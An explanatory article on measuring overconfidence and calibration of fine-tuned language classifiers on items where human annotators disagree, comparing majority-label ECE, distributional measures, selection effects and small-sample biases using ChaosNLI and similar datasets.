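# Overconfidence of fine-tuned language models on inputs where human annotators disagree

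## Confidence, calibration and annotator agreement

A text classifier sorts text into categories. It may label a social media post as hateful, offensive or normal, or decide whether one sentence follows from another. A common way to build one is to train a general language model further on examples labelled by human annotators. The classifier gives each category a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities.

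Overconfidence means confidence above some reference, and researchers use two. One is accuracy. If a model's confidence averages 95% and 80% of its answers match the labels, it is overconfident by 15 points. The other is the share of annotators who gave the same answer as the model. The two references can give different results on items where annotators disagree. A model can be scored as correct on such an item because it picked the most popular label, yet assign 99% confidence to an answer that nearly half the annotators rejected. A content moderator who sees that 99% next to a post has little reason to check the post again.

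### From text to probabilities

Developers start from a pre-trained model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has learned general patterns of language from large amounts of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task, usually with a few passes over the data and small updates to the model's weights. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, for example, Kohli (2026) fine-tuned a model of 86 million parameters with five passes over 2,179 sentence pairs. A small output layer on top of the network produces one number per category.

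These numbers are the raw scores, or logits. They can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. If $z_k$ is the logit for category $k$, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 1.56, 0.65 and 0 into probabilities of 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. It converts logits of 6, 1 and 0 into roughly 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to each logit doesn't change them. Widening the gaps moves the top probability closer to one.

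Fine-tuning also needs a measure of error to reduce, and for classifiers this is nearly always the cross-entropy loss. With a target probability $t_k$ for each category,

$$L = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k$$

The target is usually a hard label, which puts all the probability on one category, normally the majority label (the one most annotators chose). Every term in the loss but one is then zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label. With natural logarithms, and the first category as the label, the loss is 0.48 for the flatter set of probabilities above and about 0.01 for the sharper set. A soft label spreads the probability over several categories, typically in proportion to the annotators' votes, so more terms of the same formula remain.

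### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted category, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test set, because confidence is a continuous quantity and few predictions share the same value. The usual workaround is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

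$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions.

Take 100 predictions and two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for confidence above it. Suppose 40 predictions fall in the lower bin with an average confidence of 0.45, and 20 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.50. The other 60 have an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 are right, an accuracy of 0.80. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.15, and the ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11.

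ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so a high ECE can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. In this example, the 0.11 combines slight underconfidence in the lower bin with overconfidence in the upper bin. ECE can also be low when the model is overconfident on disputed items. Suppose every prediction in a bin has confidence 0.9. Half are on clear items, which the model always gets right, and half are on disputed items, which it gets right 80% of the time. Accuracy in the bin is 0.9, so the gap is zero, but the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points on the disputed items.

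ECE also requires a correct answer for each input. Most studies use the majority label, which gives majority-label ECE. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) object in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that a classifier that reproduced the human votes exactly would count as miscalibrated by this measure.

### The annotator distribution

Much of the research on disagreement uses natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In one real example, the premise is "It's absurd but I can't help it. Sir James nodded again." and the hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. A nod usually but not always signals agreement, and of 100 annotators, 63 chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction.

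The running example is an inference pair on which 100 people split 62/25/13 between entailment, neutral and contradiction. Kohli uses these numbers to illustrate a typical split, and they do not come from a particular pair. The annotator distribution is (0.62, 0.25, 0.13), and the majority label is entailment. A model with logits of 6, 1 and 0 puts 0.99 on entailment, 37 percentage points above the annotators' share. The model picked the majority label, so it is scored as correct, and a single item cannot show whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

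Annotation entropy measures how far the votes spread. If $p_i$ is the share of annotators who chose label $i$,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

For the running example, the three entropy terms are 0.296, 0.347 and 0.265, which sum to 0.91 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when all annotators agree and, with three labels, peaks at 1.10 nats when they get equal votes. For the model's probabilities of 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002, it is about 0.06 nats. Entropy doesn't depend on which label got which share, so a 13/62/25 split has the same value as 62/25/13.

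Papers report entropy in different units. Kohli uses base-2 logarithms, which give the running example an entropy of 1.31 bits. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) plots entropies normalised for the number of categories. Changing the base does not affect correlations, but raw entropies from different papers need converting to a common unit before comparison.

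An annotator distribution is also an estimate. Baan and colleagues treat each label as an independent draw from one underlying human distribution. On that assumption, the 62% in a sample of 100 has a standard error of about 5 points. With three annotators, the estimate is far worse. If the true shares were 62/25/13, three random annotators would all agree about 26% of the time and choose three different labels about 12% of the time. Many items that look settled with three labels would therefore show disagreement if more people labeled them. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that a single distribution for everyone is a simplification, since one set of votes may mix groups of people who see the item differently.

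### The datasets

ChaosNLI is the dataset that comes up most often. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced it in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They took development items from two older inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, where only three of the five original annotators had agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. This gave 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI. Another 1,532 items are the whole development set of a different task, in which annotators choose the likelier of two explanations for how one event led to another. These items were not selected for disagreement.

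Because of this selection, disputed items are much more common in the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI than in ordinary inference data, which affects how to interpret results on those parts. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which the original five annotators had all agreed. The entropy of each item's labels averaged 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI part of ChaosNLI.

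With the new votes, the majority label also changed on 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items. In one case, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the next hundred chose neutral.

Three other datasets recur:

- HateXplain, from Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), holds 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab that three annotators each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, together with the groups the posts target and the words that annotators highlighted as reasons.
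- GoEmotions, from Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), holds 58,009 Reddit comments for which three or five raters each chose one or more of 27 emotions, or neutral.
- DICES, from Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), holds two sets of conversations, 990 and 350, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, with about 70 and 120 safety ratings per conversation and demographic details of the raters.

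The number of labels per item limits how finely each dataset can measure annotator disagreement. A HateXplain post can have only three values of annotation entropy: 0 when all three annotators agree, 0.64 nats for a two-to-one split and 1.10 nats when all three differ. ChaosNLI and DICES have more labels per item, so they allow much finer distinctions.

### Why annotators split

Annotators can disagree because some were careless, because the text is ambiguous, or because they understand the text the same way but set different thresholds for applying a label. Whether a model's high confidence is a mistake depends on the cause. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), separates systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn, from random variation, which it could not.

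When annotators disagree because one of them was careless, a model's high confidence may be justified. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a harmless tweet about art that an annotator marked as offensive. Nie and colleagues tried to keep such votes out of ChaosNLI by requiring annotators to pass a test on five easy items and then a training round. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer, and annotators whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% lost access.

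In a replication, a new group of annotators supplied another 100 labels for each of 200 randomly chosen items. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the average distance between the old and new label distributions was 0.06 for SNLI items and 0.07 for MNLI items, compared with 0.38 and 0.30 for a uniform guess of one third per label. Random mistakes alone would be unlikely to reproduce the split on each item that closely. However, a habit shared by many annotators would reproduce it just as well, so the replication does not show that annotators considered every label carefully.

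A text is ambiguous when it supports more than one reading. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, discuss a premise in which Nur Jahan, wife of the emperor Jahangir, put up a building for her father, who served as Mughal Prime Minister. The hypothesis is that her husband served as Mughal Prime Minister. A reader who assumes that both sentences are about the same officeholder sees a contradiction. A reader who allows that both men may have held the post at different times answers neutral. There were 31 votes for contradiction, 45 for neutral and 24 for entailment, which neither reading supports. So even vetted annotators' votes on a single item can reflect both real ambiguity and inattention.

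Differences of threshold or value arise when annotators all understand the text but disagree about where a category begins. For example, given a stadium that squeezes in 40,000 people, three of five annotators accepted the claim that it doesn't hold many people, and two took the claim as a contradiction. Similarly, some annotators find a given swear word offensive wherever it appears, and others treat it as filler. The line between these differences and ambiguity is not sharp. Jiang and de Marneffe classify the stadium example as uncertain sentence meaning, because the text never specifies how many people count as "many", but it could equally be called a disagreement about standards.

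The mix of causes behind annotator disagreement depends on the task. Sandri and colleagues examined 2,574 disputed tweets from an offensive-language dataset and attributed 1,699 to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguity, 360 to missing context and 12 to sloppy annotation. These counts are uncertain. A single linguist did most of the coding, agreement with a second linguist on a sample of 200 was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59), and around 40% of the tweets fitted more than one category. The coders also inferred annotators' personal bias from the topic without asking them. The count for sloppy annotation is probably low largely because the dataset had strict quality control.

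It is harder to tell whether annotator disagreement in HateXplain is principled. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, find signs that differing thresholds drive many of its splits between hateful and offensive. However, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two researchers who reviewed those posts judged 335 problematic. They reviewed only posts where the classifier and label disagreed, so this is not an error rate for the dataset. One pattern they report, an inconsistent line between offensive and hateful, could itself reflect differing thresholds. Still, not every split in HateXplain should be treated as principled.

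*Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends asking the same annotators again, which is one way to tell stable views from slips. An annotator with a different threshold should repeat their answer more reliably than a careless one. But Xu and Jurgens cite work on four language tasks in which annotators contradicted their earlier answers about a quarter of the time. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or filtering annotators when they make errors, but clarifying the instructions or improving the set of labels when annotations depend on personal values.

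Even when annotators are careful, the same distribution of labels can arise in two different ways. In the Sir James case, each annotator may think the hypothesis is probably true, and the 63% may roughly reflect that shared degree of belief. In other cases, each annotator is certain of their answer, but they interpret the text differently. Jiang and de Marneffe draw this distinction and suggest experiments to test it, such as letting people answer on a sliding scale. In the running example, a model confidence of 0.62 might match a typical reader's degree of belief, or it might match only the split among annotators.

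### Two meanings of "boundary"

Papers on this subject often say that models are overconfident "near the boundary", which is misleading unless they make clear whose boundary they mean. A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs on which its two leading categories tie. Two equal probabilities cannot exceed 0.5 each, so the model necessarily has low confidence on inputs close to that boundary.

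This overconfidence concerns the border between human categories. Baan and colleagues write that categories exist but "their boundaries are fluid", and a boundary sample is an item that lies in that fluid zone. Muhumuza and colleagues define their "boundary cases" purely from the labels, without reference to a model, as posts that some annotators called hateful and others offensive, with nobody choosing normal. A classifier may place such a post far from its own decision boundary, as with the logits of 6, 1 and 0 in the running example, and so assign 99% probability to one class for a post that people find borderline.

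Boundary samples and low-agreement items overlap but are not the same. An item can sit between two readings and still draw strong agreement, because most annotators happen to choose the same one. For example, 82 of 100 annotators said that a statement about technological advances also covers advances in electronics, although not all technology is electronic. Conversely, one hurried annotator can cause a two-to-one split on a clear post, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three labels per post they cannot distinguish such a split from one caused by a real difference of threshold.

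## How to measure calibration error when people disagree

### The oracle argument

Baan and colleagues base their objection to majority-label ECE on an imaginary classifier they call the oracle, which outputs the exact annotator distribution for every item. They start by requiring that any sensible definition of calibration count the oracle as perfectly calibrated.

Majority-label ECE fails that requirement. The oracle's top answer is always the label most annotators chose, so its accuracy against majority labels is 100% in every bin. Its confidence on the running example is only 0.62, which leaves a gap of 38 points. Over a whole dataset, the oracle's ECE is one minus the average share of the majority label, so it rises as annotators disagree more. The oracle could reach an ECE of zero only by assigning probability 1 to the majority label on every item.

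However, 0.62 is too low if the probability is meant to predict whether the model's answer will match the majority vote, because an oracle that knows the whole distribution also knows which label won. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes the two readings using the example of a question-answering system. If the system should decline questions it is likely to get wrong, its probabilities should express the chance of error. If some questions have several defensible answers, its probabilities could instead express what share of people would give each one. A uniform output could therefore mean either that all the answers are plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction.

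Majority-label ECE can still be meaningful despite the oracle argument. The argument shows that a model cannot be calibrated in both senses at once on disputed items, and that an ECE figure means little unless its author says what counts as correct. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which examines language models used as annotators, compares a model's stated confidence with four targets, including an individual human's label and the human majority label, and names the target for every ECE it reports.

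### The ChaosNLI case study

Baan and colleagues tested the argument on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and evaluated it with and without temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number. They chose that number, 2.0, on the test set itself to get the best possible result from temperature scaling. Their measures include DistCE and EntCE. DistCE, the distribution error, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares. EntCE is the model's entropy minus annotation entropy.

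| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Majority-label ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Items with all labels ranked correctly | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Mean DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The oracle has the worst majority-label ECE of the three. Class-wise ECE, which checks every label's probability instead of only the top one, gives the same order: 16% for the oracle, 10% for RoBERTa and 5% after scaling. The problem is therefore treating the majority label as the correct answer, and changing the binning or averaging doesn't fix it.

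Temperature scaling removed nearly four-fifths of RoBERTa's ECE but only about 15% of its distribution error. Accuracy and ranking did not change, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order. Scaling reduced the number of items with very large errors, but it also reduced the number that RoBERTa matched almost exactly, which the averages don't show. The average EntCE rose from −0.26 to +0.12, so RoBERTa went from more certain than the annotators to less certain, on average.

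A mean DistCE of 0.22 is hard to judge without a comparison, so Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each item, used each label's share of those votes as a prediction, and scored it against all 100. On the running example, such a prediction would miss by about 0.10 on average. They also compared the spread of errors across items using KL divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Two such 20-vote classifiers had almost the same spread of errors, with a divergence of 0.004, whereas the divergence was 0.688 for RoBERTa and 0.611 for the scaled version.

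That ratio exaggerates how well a model can be expected to do. The 20 votes are among the 100 used for scoring, and with separate voters the classifier's typical error would be about a fifth larger. The 20-vote classifier also uses human votes on each test item, which a model does not have. The ratio compares histograms of errors, so it does not mean RoBERTa's errors are 150 times larger. Still, temperature scaling closed only a small part of the gap to human performance, even with its temperature tuned on the test set.

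### Measures that use the annotator distribution

Several measures compare a prediction with the votes directly. Write $p_k$ for the model's probability for label $k$ and $h_k$ for the share of annotators who chose it. Three of the measures apply to a single item:

$$\text{DistCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - h_k|$$

$$\text{Soft Brier} = \sum_k (p_k - h_k)^2$$

$$\text{KL}(h \,\|\, p) = \sum_k h_k \log\frac{h_k}{p_k}$$

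Researchers average each measure over the test set. They can also compute EntCE for a single item, and a negative value means the model spreads its probability across the labels less evenly than the annotators spread their votes. RankCS, the ranking score, is the share of items on which the model ranks all the labels in the same order as the annotators' votes.

Suppose a model predicts (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) for the running example. Judged by the majority label, its answer is right and its confidence is, if anything, 5 points too low. Against the 62/25/13 split, the same prediction has a DistCE of 0.33, a soft Brier score of 0.167 and a KL divergence of about 0.53 nats. The table adds three other predictions for the same item.

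| Entailment, neutral, contradiction | EntCE (nats) | Order correct | DistCE | Soft Brier | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | −0.68 | yes | 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.53 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | +0.17 | yes | 0.22 | 0.073 | 0.10 |
| 0.62, 0.13, 0.25 | 0 | no | 0.12 | 0.029 | 0.08 |
| 0.25, 0.62, 0.13 | 0 | no | 0.37 | 0.274 | 0.34 |

EntCE is zero for the last prediction, even though that prediction gives 62% to a label that only a quarter of annotators chose. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, not which label has which probability. RankCS measures only whether the labels are in the right order, so it scores the first two predictions as equally good and counts the third as wrong because of the order of two minor labels.

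Of DistCE, the soft Brier score and KL divergence, only KL divergence rates the overconfident first prediction as worse than the last one, which got the majority label wrong. Because KL uses a logarithm, it heavily penalizes the model for giving 1% to contradiction, which 13% of annotators chose. If the model gave contradiction 0.1% and moved the rest of that 1% to neutral, KL would rise from 0.53 to 0.78, but DistCE would stay at 0.33. If the model gave contradiction exactly zero, KL would be infinite. KL is therefore a good measure for detecting when models give too little probability to minority views, but a few extreme items can dominate its average.

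DistCE is the easiest to explain, since 0.33 means that a third of the probability is on the wrong labels. Baan and colleagues describe it as a proper scoring rule, a score that a forecaster optimises by reporting the true probabilities. That holds when the reference is the full annotator distribution, but not when it is a single vote. With a single vote, the exact answer of (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) has an expected DistCE of 0.54, while complete certainty in entailment has a lower one of 0.38. On data with one label per item, choosing models by DistCE would therefore favour the overconfidence it is meant to detect. The soft Brier score and KL divergence avoid this problem because the true distribution gets the best expected score however few votes there are.

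The soft Brier score also needs care because some researchers compute squared error against the vote shares and others against individual labels, which adds the items' own label variance. For the first prediction in the table, the first method gives 0.167 and the second gives 0.70. Kohli reports 0.118 for a model trained on hard labels and tested on ChaosNLI. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) prints the same formula but reports about 0.51 for its best ChaosNLI results. A constant prediction would score about 0.25 on Kohli's test items, so the two papers almost certainly computed different quantities.

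One advantage of squared error is that it splits into parts. Kohli sorts predictions into bins by their probability for each label and writes the average soft Brier score as

$$\text{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between predicted probability and human share in each bin, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the bins' human shares spread around the overall average, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the spread of human shares across all items, which no model can change. For Kohli's hard-label model, these terms are 0.033, 0.160 and 0.247. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives 0.120, slightly above the directly computed 0.118 because predictions within a bin are not identical.

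Uncertainty minus resolution, here 0.087, is the variation among items that share a bin. Adjusting the model's probabilities bin by bin could remove at most the other 0.033 of the error. Nearly three-quarters of the error would remain after perfect recalibration, because the model gives similar probabilities to items on which people vote differently.

Entropy correlation addresses that weakness more directly. It is the Pearson correlation, across items, between the entropy of the model's probabilities and annotation entropy. A model with a high value is least certain on the items that divide people most. The measure does not capture the overall level of confidence, since a model whose entropy is always a tenth of the annotators' has a correlation of 1. It also does not depend on which label the model prefers. For these reasons, some researchers treat calibration and predicting disagreement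 as separate abilities.

Resolution and entropy correlation can differ, although Kohli equates them. Suppose annotators split 90/10 in favour of one label on half the items and 10/90 on the rest. A model that reproduces both splits has the highest possible resolution, but its entropy correlation is undefined because every item has the same entropy. A model can raise its resolution by predicting which label is popular, as well as by predicting which items people dispute.

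None of these measures shows whether the votes are a good target for the model. *Data Annotation as Measurement* points out that annotators can agree with each other and still misread the concept in the same way, and a model that copied their votes would have a DistCE of zero. Pooling the votes also hides differences between groups. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, examined a dataset of short texts that men and women had labelled as ironic or not. The two groups called nearly the same share of texts ironic, 32% and 30%, but their majority labels differed on 26% of the texts. With few votes from each group, some of those differences must be due to chance. Even so, a model could match the pooled distribution exactly without representing either group.

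### Why annotator-label ECE remains useful

Baan and colleagues would drop ECE for disputed data. Tao and colleagues keep it but change what counts as the correct answer. For each item, they draw one label at random in proportion to the annotators' votes, then compute ECE against those labels with 15 bins. They repeat this 100 times and average the results. They argue that, in practice, someone who uses a classifier often receives one person's judgement, not a vote of 100. If a model reports 95% confidence and a randomly chosen annotator agrees 62% of the time, the model's confidence is 33 points too high for that user. The oracle has no such error because it reports 62%.

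The choice between the two versions of ECE can reverse a conclusion about whether recalibration helped. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset with three clusters of points, where annotators agree on two clusters and split 70/30 on the middle one. A small network trained on majority labels had a majority-label ECE of 3.25% and an annotator-label ECE of 6.26%. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels lowered the first to 1.11% but raised the second to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, and temperatures below one increase the network's confidence. Every point in the middle cluster had the same majority label, so higher confidence there was closer to the network's accuracy on majority labels but further from the 70% of annotators who chose that label.

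Annotator-label ECE has some of the same faults as ordinary ECE. It checks only the top answer, so a model could have the right confidence and still divide the remaining probability badly. It also averages over items. In *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020) study disagreement between medical experts. They note that a model that always outputs the overall label frequencies is perfectly calibrated. Such a model couldn't tell one item from another. Tao and colleagues report Brier scores and log scores alongside ECE partly to catch such cases.

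The random draws also inflate ECE, though this is a smaller problem. In a bin of 100 items where the model's confidence is 0.60 and 60% of annotators agree with its answer, the drawn labels might match that answer on 55 or 64 items. ECE takes the absolute gap in each round, so these chance gaps do not cancel in the average, and a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 4 points in that bin. On a test set of about 1,500 items, its overall ECE would be roughly 2 to 3 points, so a difference between methods that score 2.6% and 3.2% may not mean much. Kohli's distributional ECE avoids this problem by comparing predicted probabilities with the average human vote share in each bin, without drawing labels.

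A more basic limit of annotator-label ECE is that it counts every vote as a legitimate answer, even when an item has one true label and some annotators get it wrong. Suppose each annotator errs at random on 10% of such items. A model that is always right and always certain would then have an annotator-label ECE of 0.10. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) analyses this situation for tasks with two labels and finds that a larger test set doesn't generally remove the bias. Averaging the annotations or taking a majority vote doesn't generally remove it either. In the example, the majority of three independent annotators would still be wrong 2.8% of the time. Majority-label ECE is closer to the true calibration error here, the reverse of the oracle example. Which measure is better depends on why the annotators disagreed, and it's often impossible to tell from the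 votes alone.

### The selection effect

Many tests of overconfidence use only low-agreement items, which can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose all annotators choose the same label on half the items in a dataset, and 60% choose the majority label on each item in the other half. A model always picks the majority label and reports a confidence of 0.8. A randomly chosen annotator agrees with it 80% of the time overall, so the model is calibrated. But it is overconfident by 0.2 on the disputed half and underconfident by 0.2 on the clear half.

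A researcher who tests this model only on the disputed half will find an error of 20 points and may conclude that training made the model overconfident. The error actually arises because the model cannot distinguish disputed items from undisputed ones. Any such model will look overconfident on items selected for disagreement, however good its average confidence. If the researcher then corrects the model on the disputed items, its confidence will drop to 0.6 everywhere, which is 20 points too low for the full dataset.

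Mimori and colleagues divide the expected squared error against individual labels into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Calibration loss is the error that remains after averaging over all items with the same prediction, and it is zero here. The fault described above is grouping loss, which comes from giving the same prediction to items with different annotator distributions. It accounts for 0.08 of the error. The other 0.24 is irreducible, because even a perfect model cannot predict which annotator will provide the label.

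Real models can have both faults at once. If the example model's confidence were 0.95 on every item, it would be overconfident by 0.15 on the full dataset and by 0.35 on the disputed half. Selection accounts for 0.20 of the 0.35. If a study reports only the figure for disputed items, readers can't separate the effect of selection from the model's overall overconfidence.

RoBERTa's ECE of 0.14 in the case study was measured on ChaosNLI's selected items, so it does not estimate the model's ECE on ordinary SNLI data. Selecting items also affects ECE when majority labels are the reference. Nie and colleagues found that models were almost perfectly accurate on high-agreement items and barely better than guessing on low-agreement ones. Unless confidence drops by a matching amount on the low-agreement items, a test restricted to them will show overconfidence.

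It also affects graphs of error against annotation entropy. Tao and colleagues show that the gap between a temperature-scaled model's confidence and the annotators' share for its answer rises steadily with annotation entropy, in three combinations of dataset and model. Their explanation assumes that the model's confidence is about the same at every level of disagreement. If so, the rise follows almost by definition, because the annotators' share falls as entropy grows. The constant 0.8 model would produce a similar rise on items where it is overconfident. The slope of such a graph shows that the model's confidence does not reflect disagreement. Whether the model is overconfident overall depends on the average gap over a representative set of items.

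Selecting unanimous items creates the opposite impression. Bisharat and colleagues trained models to grade the severity of cyberbullying in Instagram comments as mild, moderate or severe, with five annotators per comment. The models had soft Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34 on unanimous comments and 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split three to two. Bisharat and colleagues attribute this difference to the models rarely giving any grade a probability near 1. For example, a prediction of 60% moderate and 40% severe scores 0.32 if all five annotators chose moderate, and zero if three chose moderate and two chose severe.

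Selecting items based on a handful of votes also picks up some that aren't really disputed. Suppose there are two labels, that 90% of people would agree on four-fifths of the items, and that 60% would agree on the remaining fifth. With five annotators, about 8% of the clear items and 58% of the disputed ones split three to two. Because clear items are so common, they make up 36% of the items selected for that split. ChaosNLI contains such items, including one where all 100 new annotators accepted that a man running a marathon is running. Jiang and de Marneffe also found MNLI items in ChaosNLI that reach 80% agreement, their threshold for a single right answer.

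Collecting new votes after selecting the items solves this part of the problem. In the example, the five original votes put the majority share at 0.60 for every selected item, but the average true share is 0.71. A model that reports 0.71 would look overconfident by at least 11 points if the researcher scored it with those votes. ChaosNLI avoids this error because Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each item after the selection. The new labels describe each item accurately, but the mix of items is still unrepresentative. To estimate general overconfidence, a study needs an unselected test set, or at least separate results for clear and disputed items and the frequency of each.

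### Errors from having few annotators

Most datasets have only three to five votes per item, which causes errors in the vote shares. These errors do not average out over a large test set, and they raise some measures of calibration error and lower others.

Estimates of entropy come out too low. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, gives the standard approximation, which in nats is

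$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{H}] - H \approx -\frac{K^* - 1}{2n}$$

where $n$ is the number of votes and $K^*$ the number of labels in real use. With three labels, the estimate is too low by about 0.33 with three votes, 0.20 with five and 0.01 with 100. The approximation is rough for very small samples. Working through all possible outcomes of three votes on the running example gives an average entropy of 0.53, although the true value is 0.91. The main reason is that three people often agree by luck, and the entropy is then zero.

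A model with the right entropy would therefore have an average EntCE of +0.38 on such items and look underconfident, while an overconfident model could look well matched. The share of the most popular label is also distorted when there are few annotators. In the running example the true share is 0.62, but the largest share among three votes averages 0.71, so comparing confidence with that share understates overconfidence by 9 points. Researchers can avoid this by using the annotators' share for the label the model predicted. The model picks that label without seeing the votes, so the average signed gap is correct with any number of annotators.

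Squared error is biased the other way. Even a perfect prediction differs from the shares in a small sample, and each difference adds to the score. The expected addition is $\sum_k h_k(1-h_k)/n$, which for the running example is 0.18 with three votes, 0.11 with five and 0.005 with 100. With three votes, the addition is larger than the true score of 0.167 for the overconfident prediction of (0.95, 0.04, 0.01). Mimori and colleagues call the uncorrected estimate "severely biased" and subtract an estimate of the noise from each item:

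$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_k \hat{h}_k(1-\hat{h}_k)$$

where $\hat{h}_k$ is the observed share. Suppose five annotators split three to two between entailment and neutral. The overconfident prediction has an uncorrected score of 0.252, the correction is 0.12, and the result is 0.132. A prediction of exactly (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) would score 0.040 before the correction and −0.080 after it. A negative squared error makes no sense for one item, and the method is valid only for averages over many items. It also needs at least two votes per item, since one vote contains no information about disagreement.

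Bisharat and colleagues leave the scores uncorrected and estimate the best score any model could reach. With five labels per comment, they put this floor at 0.069 for their cyberbullying data and report progress relative to it. They obtained the same figure from a formula and from a simulation, but both methods treat the five observed votes as the true distribution, and five votes understate disagreement. Dividing by four instead of five, as in the correction above, would raise the floor to about 0.086. Bisharat and colleagues warn that the real limit may be higher than their estimate, partly because a model may be unable to predict people's votes from the text alone. A higher floor would not change the order of the methods they compare, but it would mean that each method had closed a larger share of the gap to the floor.

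KL divergence also comes out too high, by exactly the amount that entropy comes out too low. In a check on Kohli's results, models trained on 80 of the 100 annotators' votes had a KL of 0.171 against the other 20, while the same kind of model trained and tested on all 100 had a KL of 0.136. Going from 100 test votes to 20 should add about 0.04 by itself, so the increase doesn't suggest that the models did worse with unfamiliar annotators. KL figures from datasets with different numbers of annotators are not comparable without this adjustment.

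Measuring disagreement with few annotators weakens its correlation with model uncertainty. Kohli compared entropy from small samples with entropy from all 100 annotators and found correlations of 0.44 with three votes, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. A model whose uncertainty exactly matched the 100-vote entropy of every item would therefore reach only 0.44 on a test set with three votes per item. Bisharat and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.12 between their models' uncertainty and the entropy of five votes, and they caution that noise in both quantities weakens it. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even if five votes were as unreliable as Kohli's three, correcting for that unreliability would raise the correlation only to 0.27 (0.12 / 0.44). The number of annotators needed for training is a separate matter and also varies with the metric.

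Corrections for entropy give different results when votes are scarce. The simplest, Miller–Madow, approximates the bias using the number of distinct labels that annotators chose, then adds it back. For a unanimous item, that number is one and the correction is zero. Bayesian methods, such as the commonly used NSB estimator, start from an assumption about which distributions are plausible. Empirical Bayes methods base that assumption on the other items in the dataset, so the estimate for an item with three matching votes can reflect how often such items turn out to be disputed.

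Inoshita used several of these estimators on GoEmotions, which has an average of 3.4 annotators per comment, to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could have when a randomly chosen annotator supplies the correct answer. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, the estimates ranged from 26% without correction to 39% with NSB. The estimated share of one classifier's error that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that at least about a third of that error is unavoidable. With about three votes per comment, a model can appear to be at the lowest possible error rate or far from it, depending on the estimator.

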